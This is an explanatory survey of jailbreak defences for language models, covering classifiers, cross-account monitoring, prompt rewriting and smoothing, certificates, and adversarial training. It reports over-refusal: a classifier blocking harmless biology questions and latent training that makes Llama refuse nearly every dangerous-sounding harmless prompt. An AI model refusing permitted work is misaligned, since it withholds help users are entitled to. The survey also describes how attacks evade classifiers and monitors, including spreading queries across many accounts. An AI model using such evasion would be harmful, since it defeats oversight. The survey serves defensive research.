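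Anthropic at first blocked almost every biology question put to Fable 5. It later rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, generated new data and retrained the classifier. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), this cut blocked biology requests by about 85%. Blocked requests go to a less capable model, so a user whose harmless request is blocked usually still gets an answer, though a somewhat worse one. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research, because the classifier still blocked requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

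Better training can't remove this problem entirely, because professionals and attackers often make the same requests, as Talos found in its logs. In describing Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and with whose permission, which a prompt may not reveal. A developer who wants to serve these professionals has to verify their identity as well as read their requests.

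### Monitoring across many queries

All the classifiers described so far assess one exchange or conversation at a time, so an attacker can keep trying until an attempt gets through. The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026) reports an automated black-box attack that beat two deployed classifiers, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, for a few hundred dollars and 660,000 to 800,000 queries each.

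The price covers only the queries. The institute spent months developing the attack, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it even with the institute's help. More importantly, the institute worked on OpenAI's classifier using accounts exempt from bans, while repeated flags would probably have led to a ban on a standard account. Anthropic and OpenAI have since added specific countermeasures.

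The institute doubts that better classifiers alone can stop such attacks, and recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many interactions. The simplest way to do this is to count how often each account triggers a classifier. Suppose a company bans an account after 100 blocked queries, and half of an attacker's 660,000 queries are blocked. The attacker would need 3,300 accounts. This makes the attack much harder if accounts require a verified identity or a payment card, but less so if the attacker can buy stolen accounts in bulk.

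An attacker who spreads the work over many accounts may stay below any such limit. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a monitor for cyberattacks in which each account performs one harmless-looking part of the job. An ordinary monitor caught these attacks only about a fifth as often as it caught earlier attacks by AI agents.

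Their monitor works in four steps:

1. An ordinary monitor gives each new request a suspicion score.
2. A second model converts the request and its context into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that similar requests have similar numbers.
3. The program assigns the request to the most similar existing group, or starts a new group if none is close enough.
4. If the request itself looks suspicious, or its group has collected enough suspicious material from different accounts, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether they form an attack.

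Grouping makes this fast enough for live use. For example, with 100,000 earlier conversations in 1,000 groups, the program compares a new request with 1,000 group averages instead of 100,000 conversations. Only a few requests reach the last step, so the extra delay is negligible for about 99% of traffic.

In simulated traffic, the monitor caught distributed attacks about 30% earlier than an ordinary monitor. During two months of red teaming, it also caught ordinary jailbreaks because the attackers reused variants of the same prompt across accounts. But its advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew, and the simulations contained only 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Attacks are far rarer on a real service, so the benefit there could be considerably smaller.

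Image researchers were the first to propose flagging a user whose new picture was too similar to earlier ones, since an attacker searching for an adversarial example sends many near-copies. Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) explain in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* that this is harder with text because attackers can reword a request freely and many harmless users ask similar things. They found that grouping similar queries cut the success rate of one unmodified automated attack from 77% to 0%, but attackers who adapted to the grouping succeeded nearly every time.

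## Rewriting the prompt before the model reads it

Input preprocessing changes the prompt before the model reads it, in the hope of destroying any attack the prompt contains. Unlike a filter or classifier, it doesn't have to recognise the attack first. Optimised suffixes look like a good target because they depend on an exact string of tokens, while an ordinary request usually still makes sense after rewording.

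### Paraphrasing

Jain and colleagues asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) to paraphrase each prompt in at most 100 tokens, and gave the target model only the paraphrase. ChatGPT usually kept the request and dropped the suffix. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model | Attack, no defence | Attack, paraphrased | Plain harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79 | 5 | 5 |
| Guanaco | 96 | 33 | 31 |
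| Alpaca | 96 | 88 | 95 |

On Vicuna and Guanaco, paraphrasing removed nearly all of the suffix's effect. But the model still has to refuse the plain harmful request that remains. Alpaca complied with 95% of such requests, so removing the suffix made little difference. Compliance fell only to 88%, and even that fall came from ChatGPT, which did the paraphrasing and sometimes refused to paraphrase requests it recognised as harmful. Paraphrasing can only restore the refusals a model already had, so a developer should first measure how often the model refuses harmful requests without any attack. Paraphrasing is also a poor defence against fluent jailbreaks, because a good paraphrase preserves their meaning, including any false claim to have permission.

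Paraphrasing made answers to harmless AlpacaEval instructions about 10% worse by the benchmark's measure, and 15% worse with Guanaco. Part of the loss may come from ChatGPT occasionally answering an instruction instead of paraphrasing it, which led Vicuna to thank the user for the information. Jain and colleagues expect larger losses for prompts that contain worked examples, and a limit of 100 tokens rules out long documents. They therefore suggest paraphrasing only the prompts that a detector has flagged.

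An attacker with full access to the paraphraser can also make it reproduce an attack string exactly, as Jain and colleagues confirmed using Llama 2 as the paraphraser. This should be harder if the paraphraser is secret, but they didn't test that. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) raises the same concern about every defence that relies on a second language model, since the developer may have to defend that model too.

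### Retokenisation

Retokenisation changes how the tokeniser divides the text, but not the text itself. Many language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which builds its vocabulary by starting with single characters and repeatedly merging the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large body of text. The tokeniser then applies the same merges, in the same order, to every new prompt.

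Suppose the list contains seven merges that build the word "studying". The first four produce "st", "ud", "stud" and "study", the next two produce "in" and "ing", and the last joins "study" and "ing". If the tokeniser skips the last merge, the model receives the same letters as two tokens, "study" and "ing". If it also skips the merge that adds the "y", the model receives three tokens, "stud", "y" and "ing".

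Jain and colleagues used BPE-dropout, which randomly skips some of the merges. They expected this to break up the token combinations that a suffix relies on. They also expected models to handle harmless text split this way, since misspellings produce broken tokens throughout the training data. The table gives attack success rates in percent with normal tokens and with 40% of merges dropped, the setting that worked best for Vicuna and Guanaco. The success rates without a defence differ slightly from those in the paraphrasing test.

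| Model | Attack, normal | Attack, 40% dropped | Plain request, normal | Plain request, 40% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79 | 52 | 6 | 11 |
| Guanaco | 95 | 52 | 31 | 33 |
| Falcon | 70 | 78 | 78 | 73 |

This defence was much weaker than paraphrasing. About half the attacks on Vicuna and Guanaco still worked, and it didn't help Falcon at all. It also lowered answer quality nearly as much as a stronger defence might. The AlpacaEval score fell from 54.4% to 47.6% for Vicuna and from 53.2% to 48.9% for Guanaco.

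Vicuna and Guanaco also refused plain harmful requests less often when the requests were retokenised. The changes at this drop rate are small, and Falcon refused more often. Jain and colleagues suspect that safety training teaches a model to refuse requests only in their usual tokenisation, and suggest dropping merges during that training as well. Until someone does so, a developer who uses retokenisation should check that it doesn't make the model comply with more plain harmful requests.

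### Random changes and a vote

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, started from the observation that optimised suffixes are fragile. Changing 10% of the characters in a suffix, by inserting new ones or overwriting a continuous stretch, reduced its success rate to below 1%. A defender doesn't know where the suffix is, or whether there is one, so SmoothLLM changes characters throughout the prompt:

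1. It makes $N$ copies of the prompt.
2. It randomly changes $q$ percent of the characters in each copy.
3. The model answers every copy.
4. A judge program labels each answer as jailbroken or not.
5. The system takes a majority vote and returns a randomly chosen answer from the winning side.

One altered copy may leave the attack intact, but several copies are less likely to do so. Suppose there are five copies and each defeats the attack with probability 0.8. The probability that at least three do so is

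$$\sum_{t=3}^{5}\binom{5}{t}0.8^t\,0.2^{5-t} = 0.205+0.410+0.328 \approx 0.94$$

The vote can also be less safe than a single copy. If each copy defeats the attack with probability 0.4, a majority does so with probability 0.32.

In its original tests, SmoothLLM reduced the success rate of GCG suffixes from 98% to below 1% on Vicuna and from 51% to below 1% on Llama 2, using more than six copies of the prompt with randomly replaced characters. With two copies, the rates were about 14% and 3%. Against PAIR, whose prompts are fluent, it halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4 but cut it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. Robey and colleagues also tried to adapt GCG to the defence. Random character changes block the gradient that GCG needs, so they attacked a substitute that mixes tokens, and the resulting suffixes did no better than ordinary ones. This is weak evidence of robustness, because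 suffixes optimised on a poor substitute could fail even if the defence were weak.

If the judge labels most answers as jailbroken, the algorithm returns one of them. This makes sense when the judge only looks for refusal phrases, because it also labels helpful answers to harmless questions as jailbroken. But a developer whose judge reliably recognises harmful answers could block them directly, without a vote. Phrase matching also counted a reply as a jailbreak when the model only said that a badly garbled question made no sense.

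SmoothLLM needs $N$ answers for each prompt. Robey and colleagues compare this favourably with GCG, because the defence runs the model at most about 20 times per prompt, while GCG runs it about 256,000 times to produce one suffix. However, the service must also do these runs for every harmless prompt, and an attacker can reuse a suffix. Answer quality also falls. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, using 20 copies of each prompt with 5% of the characters changed reduced Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3% and Vicuna's from 77.4% to 71.9%.

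### The guarantee behind the vote

Robey and colleagues also proved a formula for the probability that the defence succeeds. They assume that a suffix is "$k$-unstable", meaning that the attack fails if at least $k$ of the suffix's characters change and works otherwise. The probability $\alpha$ that one copy defeats the attack is therefore the probability that the random changes alter at least $k$ suffix characters. The binomial sum above then gives the probability that the vote defeats the attack.

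In their data for Llama 2, the average prompt had 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Replacing 10% of the characters changes 16, and about nine of these fall in the suffix. If changing $k=5$ suffix characters is enough to break the attack, roughly 99% of copies defeat it. If $k=17$, no copy can, because only 16 characters change, and the guarantee is worthless however many copies vote. The defender has to know $k$, but it depends on the attack, which may not exist yet.

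Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on Vicuna and Llama 2 and found no such sharp limit. Attack success declined gradually as more characters changed. For GCG on Llama 2 with randomly replaced characters, the curve was approximately

$$\mathrm{ASR}(k) = 0.292\,e^{-0.376k}+0.013$$

They therefore replaced the assumption with a weaker one. A suffix is "$(k,\varepsilon)$-unstable" if the attack works with probability at most $\varepsilon$ after $k$ or more changes. A developer who accepts $\varepsilon=0.05$ can solve the equation for $k$, which gives 5.49, and round up to 6. In their example, ten copies are then typically enough to defeat the attack 95% of the time.

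This is more realistic but a weaker guarantee. The curve describes attacks that Kumarappan and Mehrotra had already collected, on two 7-billion-parameter models, from an attacker who doesn't adapt. An average also doesn't show how well the worst suffixes work. If 5% of suffixes still work after every change and the rest never do, the measured rate is 5%, but using more copies won't stop the suffixes that always work.

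A more general condition applies to any defence that votes on altered copies. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, proved that the vote succeeds with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ if

$$\alpha \ge \frac{1}{2}+\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}}$$

For ten copies and a 95% success rate, this bound requires $\alpha$ to be about 0.89. The exact binomial calculation requires only about 0.70 if ties count as refusals, so the bound is conservative. It has the same weakness as the other guarantees, because nobody can know $\alpha$ for an attack they haven't seen.

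### Erasing tokens and checking what remains

*Erase-and-check*, from *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on how fragile the attack is. It uses a safety filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. The filter checks the whole prompt, then the prompt without its last token, without its last two, and so on up to $d$ tokens. If it flags any of these versions, the system rejects the prompt.

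Suppose an attacker adds a suffix of at most $d$ tokens to a harmful request. One of the shortened versions is then the original request. If the filter flags the original, the system also rejects the attack, whatever the suffix contains. The detection rate under attack is therefore at least as high as the filter's detection rate on plain harmful requests. This proven lower limit is called a certificate, and the developer can calculate it without running any attacks.

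Kumar and colleagues certified 92% detection on AdvBench with Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 test requests with DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task. Without erasing, a GCG suffix of 12 tokens reduced DistilBERT's detection rate to zero.

The certificate can also cover tokens elsewhere in the prompt, but the number of checks grows quickly. The table gives the number of checks for a 100-token prompt when the attacker may add up to 20 tokens.

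| Where the attacker may add tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 1,811 |
| Anywhere, not necessarily together | More than $10^{20}$ |

With DistilBERT on one graphics processor, checking for a single block of up to 30 tokens took 0.3 seconds per prompt. Checking for scattered tokens took 0.32 seconds for up to two tokens and 28 seconds for up to six.

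Each extra check can also raise a false alarm. Erasing the last few words of the harmless question "How do I kill a process on Linux?" leaves "How do I kill a". Kumar and colleagues trained DistilBERT on shortened versions of safe prompts to reduce these false alarms. With up to 20 tokens erased from the end, the procedure accepted 98% of safe prompts with DistilBERT and 97% with Llama 2. A false-positive rate of 2% would still produce about 20,000 false alarms in the earlier example of a million prompts.

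Checking only a random 30% of the shortened versions detected over 90% of GCG attacks in under 0.03 seconds. The certificate no longer holds, however, because the original request may not be among the versions checked.

### The defences on the same attacks

Later methods try to avoid giving the model garbled text. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) rewrites copies of the prompt in ways that preserve its meaning, such as paraphrases, summaries and translations, instead of changing characters at random, and then takes a vote. Lin and colleagues combine both ideas by damaging each copy at random, then rewriting it into normal text.

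They compared the methods on four models, and the table shows their results for Vicuna. For the two rewriting methods, it uses the versions that learn which rewrite suits each prompt. AutoDAN-Turbo is an automated attack that combines different jailbreak strategies. The adaptive test ran PAIR directly against the defended model. The first four columns of numbers give attack success in percent, and the last gives accuracy on harmless instructions.

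| Defence | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | Adaptive PAIR | Harmless instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2 | 98 | 80 | – | 38.1 |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6 | 52 | 52 | 60 | 19.8 |
| Erase-and-check | 0 | 6 | 37 | 12 | 19.3 |
| Semantic smoothing | 2.2 | 22 | 44 | 28 | 35.4 |
| Damage, then rewrite | 0 | 20 | 38 | 22 | 36.7 |

SmoothLLM and erase-and-check roughly halved the model's accuracy on harmless instructions, while the two rewriting methods preserved most of it. No method came close to stopping AutoDAN-Turbo, including the one described in its title as guaranteed. The adaptive attack raised success only slightly, but PAIR was not designed to defeat these defences, so a purpose-built attack might do better. Lin and colleagues' own method took 7.7 seconds per prompt with ten copies, compared with 0.7 seconds for a single run. With two copies it took 1.6 seconds and still stopped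 about 99% of GCG attacks on Llama 2.

### Randomised smoothing and its certified radius

SmoothLLM adapts randomised smoothing, a defence for image classifiers whose standard form Jeremy Cohen and colleagues published in 2019. The defence adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common label. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the top label has a probability of at least $p_A$ on noisy copies, and every other label has at most $p_B$, no change to the picture with an $\ell_2$ norm below

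$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can alter the result. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and $R$ is the certified radius.

With $\sigma=0.25$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius is $0.25 \times 1.28 = 0.32$. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers. An attacker who changes them all by the same amount can move each by only about 0.0008, on a scale from 0 to 1, before the picture leaves the certified region.

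This certificate covers every possible attack within the radius, including attacks not yet invented. The developer estimates $p_A$ and $p_B$ by sampling noisy copies of the picture, without assuming anything about how fragile an attack is. SmoothLLM also uses a vote but doesn't provide this guarantee. However, the sampling takes a lot of computation. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) note in *DiffBreak* that certificates for defences of this kind need thousands of samples per picture, and that some changes outside the certified radius are still invisible to people.

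Erase-and-check has an easier task in one respect, because it only has to prevent harmful prompts from passing as harmless. As Kumar and colleagues point out, few people would try to make a harmless prompt look harmful.

### Diffusion purification

The closest image counterpart to paraphrasing is diffusion purification, the preprocessing defence that nobody had broken when the Maryland study appeared. Nie and colleagues introduced it in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). The defence adds random noise to a picture, then uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to remove the noise step by step. An ordinary classifier labels the result. There must be enough noise to drown out the attacker's changes, but not so much that it destroys the details the classifier needs.

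The defence looked strong in early tests, partly because its many random steps obscured the gradients that attackers follow. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) recalculated its accuracy on small colour pictures under attacks of the same size. The accuracy was 74% with one way of approximating the gradients and 47% with another.

Kassis and colleagues then found errors in how earlier attacks computed gradients through the defence. They also objected that most tests purified the final attack picture only once. Purification adds random noise, so an attacker whose picture fails can submit it again and may succeed, as with repeated jailbreak attempts. With corrected gradients and several purifications per picture, accuracy fell below 17.19%. A majority vote over many purified copies restored some of the protection, but when the team switched to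 smooth changes that spread across neighbouring pixels, accuracy fell to about 0% even with the vote.

They also proved that an attacker who follows the gradient through the whole system is in effect attacking the diffusion model, a neural network with weaknesses of its own. The attacker can steer it into producing a picture that the classifier gets wrong. The paraphraser that repeats an attack string has much the same problem.

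Newer purifiers may do better. *TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) repeatedly adjusts the picture using the diffusion model's estimates at several noise levels. Under the smooth attack from *DiffBreak*, two standard purifiers scored 0%, while an earlier method of this newer type scored 85% and a version of TARO 90%. Wesego and Rooshenas ran this test on their own defence, with only 64 pictures in each of three trials. The original purifier also looked strong in its inventors' tests, so it is too early to say that TARO withstands adaptive attack. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) adds that researchers still disagree on how such tests should treat randomness.

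Simpler preprocessing does no better. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested AI agents that read web-shop pages as images. With JPEG compression, accuracy under attack was 40%, but it fell to 8% when the attacker accounted for the compression. With added noise, it fell from 40% to 12% when the attacker accounted for the noise.

### Why the certificates don't cover reworded requests

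A certified radius covers images that differ from the original by a small total amount, and erase-and-check covers prompts that contain the original request plus a few extra tokens. Rewriting a harmful request as a scene in a story may change every token, which puts the prompt far outside both limits. Deleting tokens from the story doesn't recover the original request, because the story doesn't contain it.

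Pratap and colleagues tested this with their 100 fluent jailbreaks on six open models. The average success rate was 13.3% with no defence, 13.2% with erase-and-check, 15.2% with SmoothLLM and 16.0% with semantic smoothing. Four of the models had refused every prompt without a defence, so only the other two, Microsoft's Phi-4 and IBM's Granite 4.1, could improve. SmoothLLM raised the success rate from 24% to 38% on Phi-4 and lowered it from 56% to 49% on Granite 4.1, though the drop could easily be due to chance.

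The success rate with erase-and-check was the same whether it erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. In all 1,800 tests, the filter gave every version of a prompt the same label, so erasing tokens never revealed a harmful request that the filter had missed. The certificate is mathematically correct, but it provides no guarantee for these prompts.

To cover reworded jailbreaks, a certificate would have to apply to every text that makes the same harmful request. Deleting tokens can't produce all those texts, and no simple count of changes separates them from harmless ones. The developer would need a filter that recognises the request in any wording, which guard classifiers already try to do.

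## Training the model on attacks

Unlike filters and rewriting, adversarial training changes the model's weights, in the hope that a model trained on some attacks will also resist attacks it hasn't seen.

### One training step for an image classifier

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described the method as a contest between two optimisations. Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss small on the training pictures. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small on the worst allowed version of each picture:

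$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here $x$ is a picture, $y$ its correct label and $\mathcal{S}$ the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner maximization is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimization trains the network on the altered pictures. If the loss is small for every allowed change, no allowed attack can succeed. In practice, the developer can only estimate the maximum.

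Mądry and colleagues estimated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues in smaller steps. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes, with pixel values from 0 to 255. If the attacker may change each value by at most 8, one training step works like this:

1. The program starts each picture in the batch at a random point within the limit.
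2. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture and moves every pixel value by 2 in the direction that raises the loss.
3. It moves any value that is now more than 8 from the original back to the limit.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has made seven moves.
5. It computes the loss on the altered pictures, using their original labels, and adjusts the weights to lower that loss.

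Suppose a pixel has a value of 100 and the attack may move it anywhere between 92 and 108. If it starts at 97 and the gradient always points towards a higher value, it goes to 99, 101, 103, 105 and 107, then stops at 108. When the same picture comes up again, the network's weights have changed, so the program computes a new attack.

The attack used in training also has to be strong. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several pictures, and the final losses were always similar, which suggests that other attacks using the gradient rarely do much better than PGD. When they trained on the one-step attack with a large limit on the size of the change, the network learned to handle that attack but had no resistance to PGD. The one-step attacks were also generated anew at every training step, so fresh attacks don't help much if they are weak.

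### What adversarial training has achieved on images

The 2017 CIFAR-10 network, which was trained on attacks, correctly labelled 87.3% of unaltered pictures and 45.8% of pictures altered by a 20-step attack. A network of the same design with ordinary training correctly labelled 95.2% of unaltered pictures.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, now tracks progress using AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. RobustBench generally excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation loop, such as diffusion purification, because these often only make the gradient harder to follow. The table lists the top entries from Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench*, a copy of the project's documentation stored in February 2026.

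| Pictures | Largest change to a pixel value | Accuracy, unaltered (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8 | 75.22 | 42.66 |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes, larger pictures) | 4 | 78.62 | 59.68 |

The ordinary networks listed for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet score 0% under the same attacks, so the gain is large. The exact CIFAR-10 record is uncertain because *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives 75.28% for a model that the copied documentation lists at 73.10%.

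The leaderboard makes the loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures look small because the robust network is much larger than the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, which scores 94.78%, and learned from far more pictures. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. Where the accuracy of an ordinary model with exactly the same design was known, the robust models scored on average 7.9 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10, 14.0 lower on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 lower on ImageNet.

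The other main drawback is the computation required. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), who trained the top CIFAR-10 model, estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary step. Their model used 300 million distinct generated pictures, while the original training set has 50,000.

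They also estimated how much further this could go. They trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of data, then fitted the loss to a formula. For perfectly realistic generated pictures, it is

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^\alpha}+\frac{B}{D^\beta}+E$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ the number of training pictures and $E$ the loss that remains however large both become. The other letters are fitted constants. By this formula, accuracy under attack levels off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 modern graphics processors.

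People also scored only about 90%, because some attacks had changed what the picture showed. Three members of the team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked pictures that the best model got wrong, and by their criteria 727 no longer clearly showed the labelled object. Without those, the model's accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%. The human study was very small, but it suggests that part of the remaining gap exists because the norm bound doesn't reliably preserve a picture's meaning.

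Adversarial training can also make a network worse at handling changes it didn't train on. In an example from the RobustBench documentation, an ordinary network correctly labelled 74.4% of pictures with heavy artificial fog, while three adversarially trained networks correctly labelled 22.0% to 38.8%. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which helps on average across many kinds of image corruption.

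### Why the method doesn't carry over directly to language

Finding the inner maximum takes far more computation for an optimised suffix than for an image. If each suffix takes two hours on one GPU, finding one for each of 10,000 harmful prompts takes more than two years. Training would have changed the weights by then, so the early suffixes would be attacks on an outdated version of the model.

The other difficulty is choosing which prompts to attack during training. In computer vision, every image has a correct label, so an attack on any image can produce a wrong one. Most prompts in a chatbot's training data are harmless, and the model should answer them with or without an added suffix, so a jailbreak has no refusal to overcome. Jain and colleagues note that a model trained only on harmful prompts, where the correct answer is a refusal, quickly learns to refuse everything.

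They instead mixed harmful prompts from a collection of red-team attempts into ordinary instruction data. They trained LLaMA on the instructions used to make Alpaca. In the mixed versions, 20% of the samples were harmful prompts paired with a refusal. The first row of the table is ordinary Alpaca.

| Starting model | Harmful prompts in the mix | AlpacaEval score (%) | Plain harmful request succeeds (%) | Request with suffix succeeds (%) |
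|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | None | 48.5 | 95 | 96 |
| LLaMA | 20% | 45.0 | 94 | 96 |
| Alpaca | 20%, for 500 steps | 47.4 | 89 | 95 |

The training did almost nothing against the suffixes, which is unsurprising because it included none. It also barely taught the model to refuse plain harmful requests, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether red-team prompts would help a model that already refuses reliably.

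Jain and colleagues also tried penalizing harmful answers. For each harmful prompt, they lowered the loss on a refusal and raised the loss on the harmful answer from the collection. With 20% harmful prompts, the model repeated "cannot" or "harm" in reply to most instructions. With 10% or 5%, it repeated a single token for almost every prompt. A likely reason is that the loss on an answer with probability $p$, $-\log p$, has no upper limit. Training can keep raising this loss long after the harmful answer has become improbable, and damage everything else the model has learned.

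### Refreshing suffixes during training

R2D2, a defence released in 2024 with the HarmBench benchmark, reduced the computation by keeping a pool of suffixes throughout training instead of starting from scratch at each step. At each step, it takes some suffixes from the pool, improves them with a few GCG steps against the current model, trains the model on them and puts them back. It occasionally replaces some suffixes with new ones to keep the pool varied.

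The training raises the probability of a refusal and lowers that of the harmful answer, and it includes ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. To lower the harmful answer's probability $p$, R2D2 minimises the loss $-\log(1-p)$. This loss is 0.69 at $p=0.5$ but 0.01 at $p=0.01$, so lowering $p$ further barely reduces it.

In HarmBench's tests, GCG rarely got past the resulting model, but PAIR, which writes fluent prompts, still succeeded about half the time. The model had learned to resist the kind of attack it was trained on, much as an adversarially trained image classifier does.

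### Attacking embeddings and activations

Continuous adversarial training, also from 2024, changes a token's embedding, the list of continuous numbers into which a language model first converts it, instead of searching over tokens. The trainer can adjust these numbers in small steps along the gradient, within a limit, just as PGD adjusts pixels. Zou and colleagues could rarely turn such changes back into text, but training doesn't require this. Finding the inner maximum again takes a handful of gradient steps instead of hours of search.

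Latent adversarial training changes the activations deeper in the network, at one or more layers. The targeted version searches for a change that makes the model produce a particular harmful answer, then trains the model to refuse despite that change. Very different prompts may have similar effects on the activations, so this training might also protect against attacks nobody has written yet.

Both methods bring back a norm bound, this time on shifts in the embeddings. A small shift need not correspond to any rewording of the prompt, and a reworded prompt may shift the embeddings by much more than the bound allows. Developers therefore have to test whether the protection extends to fluent jailbreaks.

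Latent training can also make a model refuse far too many harmless requests. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compares latent training with the paper's own method, described below, on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The table shows how many of these prompts each model answered.

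| Training | Llama 3.1 8B (%) | Qwen2.5 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92.4 | 94.8 |
| Latent adversarial training | 0.4 | 55.2 |
| Joint training (Liu and colleagues) | 94.8 | 96.4 |

Latent training almost eliminated harmful answers, but on Llama it did so by making the model refuse nearly every request that sounded dangerous. Liu and colleagues were testing a competing method, and different settings might have given a better balance between preventing harmful answers and answering harmless requests.

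### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers, introduced in 2024, change how the model represents harmful content internally and don't use attacks in training at all. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and collects two sets of text, one harmful and one harmless. If $h_0$ stands for the frozen model's activations on a text and $h$ for those of the model in training, the loss is roughly

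$$\mathcal{L} = c_1 \max\big(0, \cos(h_0, h)\big) + c_2 \,\lVert h_0 - h \rVert_2$$

The first term applies to harmful text and the second to harmless text, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ set their relative weight. The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Training therefore pushes the activations on harmful text away from their original direction and keeps those on harmless text where they were. If a jailbreak gets the model to start a harmful answer, the model no longer produces the activations it needs to continue, and its output usually turns into nonsense.

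Like a filter on answers, circuit breakers should work whatever the jailbreak looks like. But the developer can redirect only the activations that the training texts produce, and an attacker can look for a prompt that leads to the same content through different activations. Nasr and colleagues broke circuit breakers with adaptive attacks in 2025. In tests by Liu and colleagues, circuit breakers preserved Qwen's abilities but reduced the share of harmful answers to one benchmark's jailbreak prompts only from 30.3% to 29.7%.

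### Training an attacker and a defender together

Since 2025, several groups have replaced the suffix search with a second language model, trained by reinforcement learning to favor the kinds of attack that succeed. Once trained, the model writes an attack for each prompt in a single pass, without a new search.

In Self-RedTeam, the method of Liu and colleagues, a single model plays both parts. A round goes as follows:

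1. The program gives the attacker a simple request. Half of the 26,000 requests are harmful and half are harmless.
2. The attacker rewrites the request. It tries to disguise a harmful one, and to make a harmless one sound dangerous.
3. The defender answers without seeing the original request or the attacker's reasoning.
4. A guard classifier judges whether the rewritten prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether it is a refusal.
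5. The program rewards both parts and updates the model.

One part of the reward is for harmless answers and another is for refusing the right prompts. If each part is scored +1 or −1, the defender gets 2 points for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, 0 for refusing a harmless prompt, and −2 for giving a harmful answer. The attacker gets the opposite score on these parts and also earns points for keeping the request's original intent.

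The harmless requests solve a problem that Jain and colleagues faced. An attack on a harmless request now succeeds if the defender wrongly refuses it, so the defender can't win by refusing everything.

Liu and colleagues also prove that the defender gives a safe response to every prompt if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. The proof applies to a simplified version of the game, in which a refusal always scores 0 and an unsafe answer scores less. At equilibrium the defender must average at least 0, because it could refuse every prompt. If it gave an answer scoring below 0 to some prompt, the attacker would gain by always sending that prompt, so no such prompt exists. The proof is correct, but nobody can check whether a real model has reached the equilibrium. "Safe" also means only that the reward model rates the response as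 safe, and in practice the attacker tries only a tiny part of all possible prompts.

*AdvGame*, a method from Meta, uses two separate models. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that a model able to write harmful attacks is itself unsafe, since a user with the right prompt could get it to write them. The benchmark results of Liu and colleagues don't show whether this is true, because they measure how the model behaves as a defender.

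The two groups also disagree about the rewards. Paulus and colleagues say that if the attacker always gets the opposite of the defender's reward, it can win by making the defender write gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. They instead reward the attacker when the defender complies with a harmful request or declines a harmless one. A judge compares pairs of answers, because language models are better at choosing between two answers than at giving consistent scores. The defender learns to offer safe, related information in place of a bare refusal.

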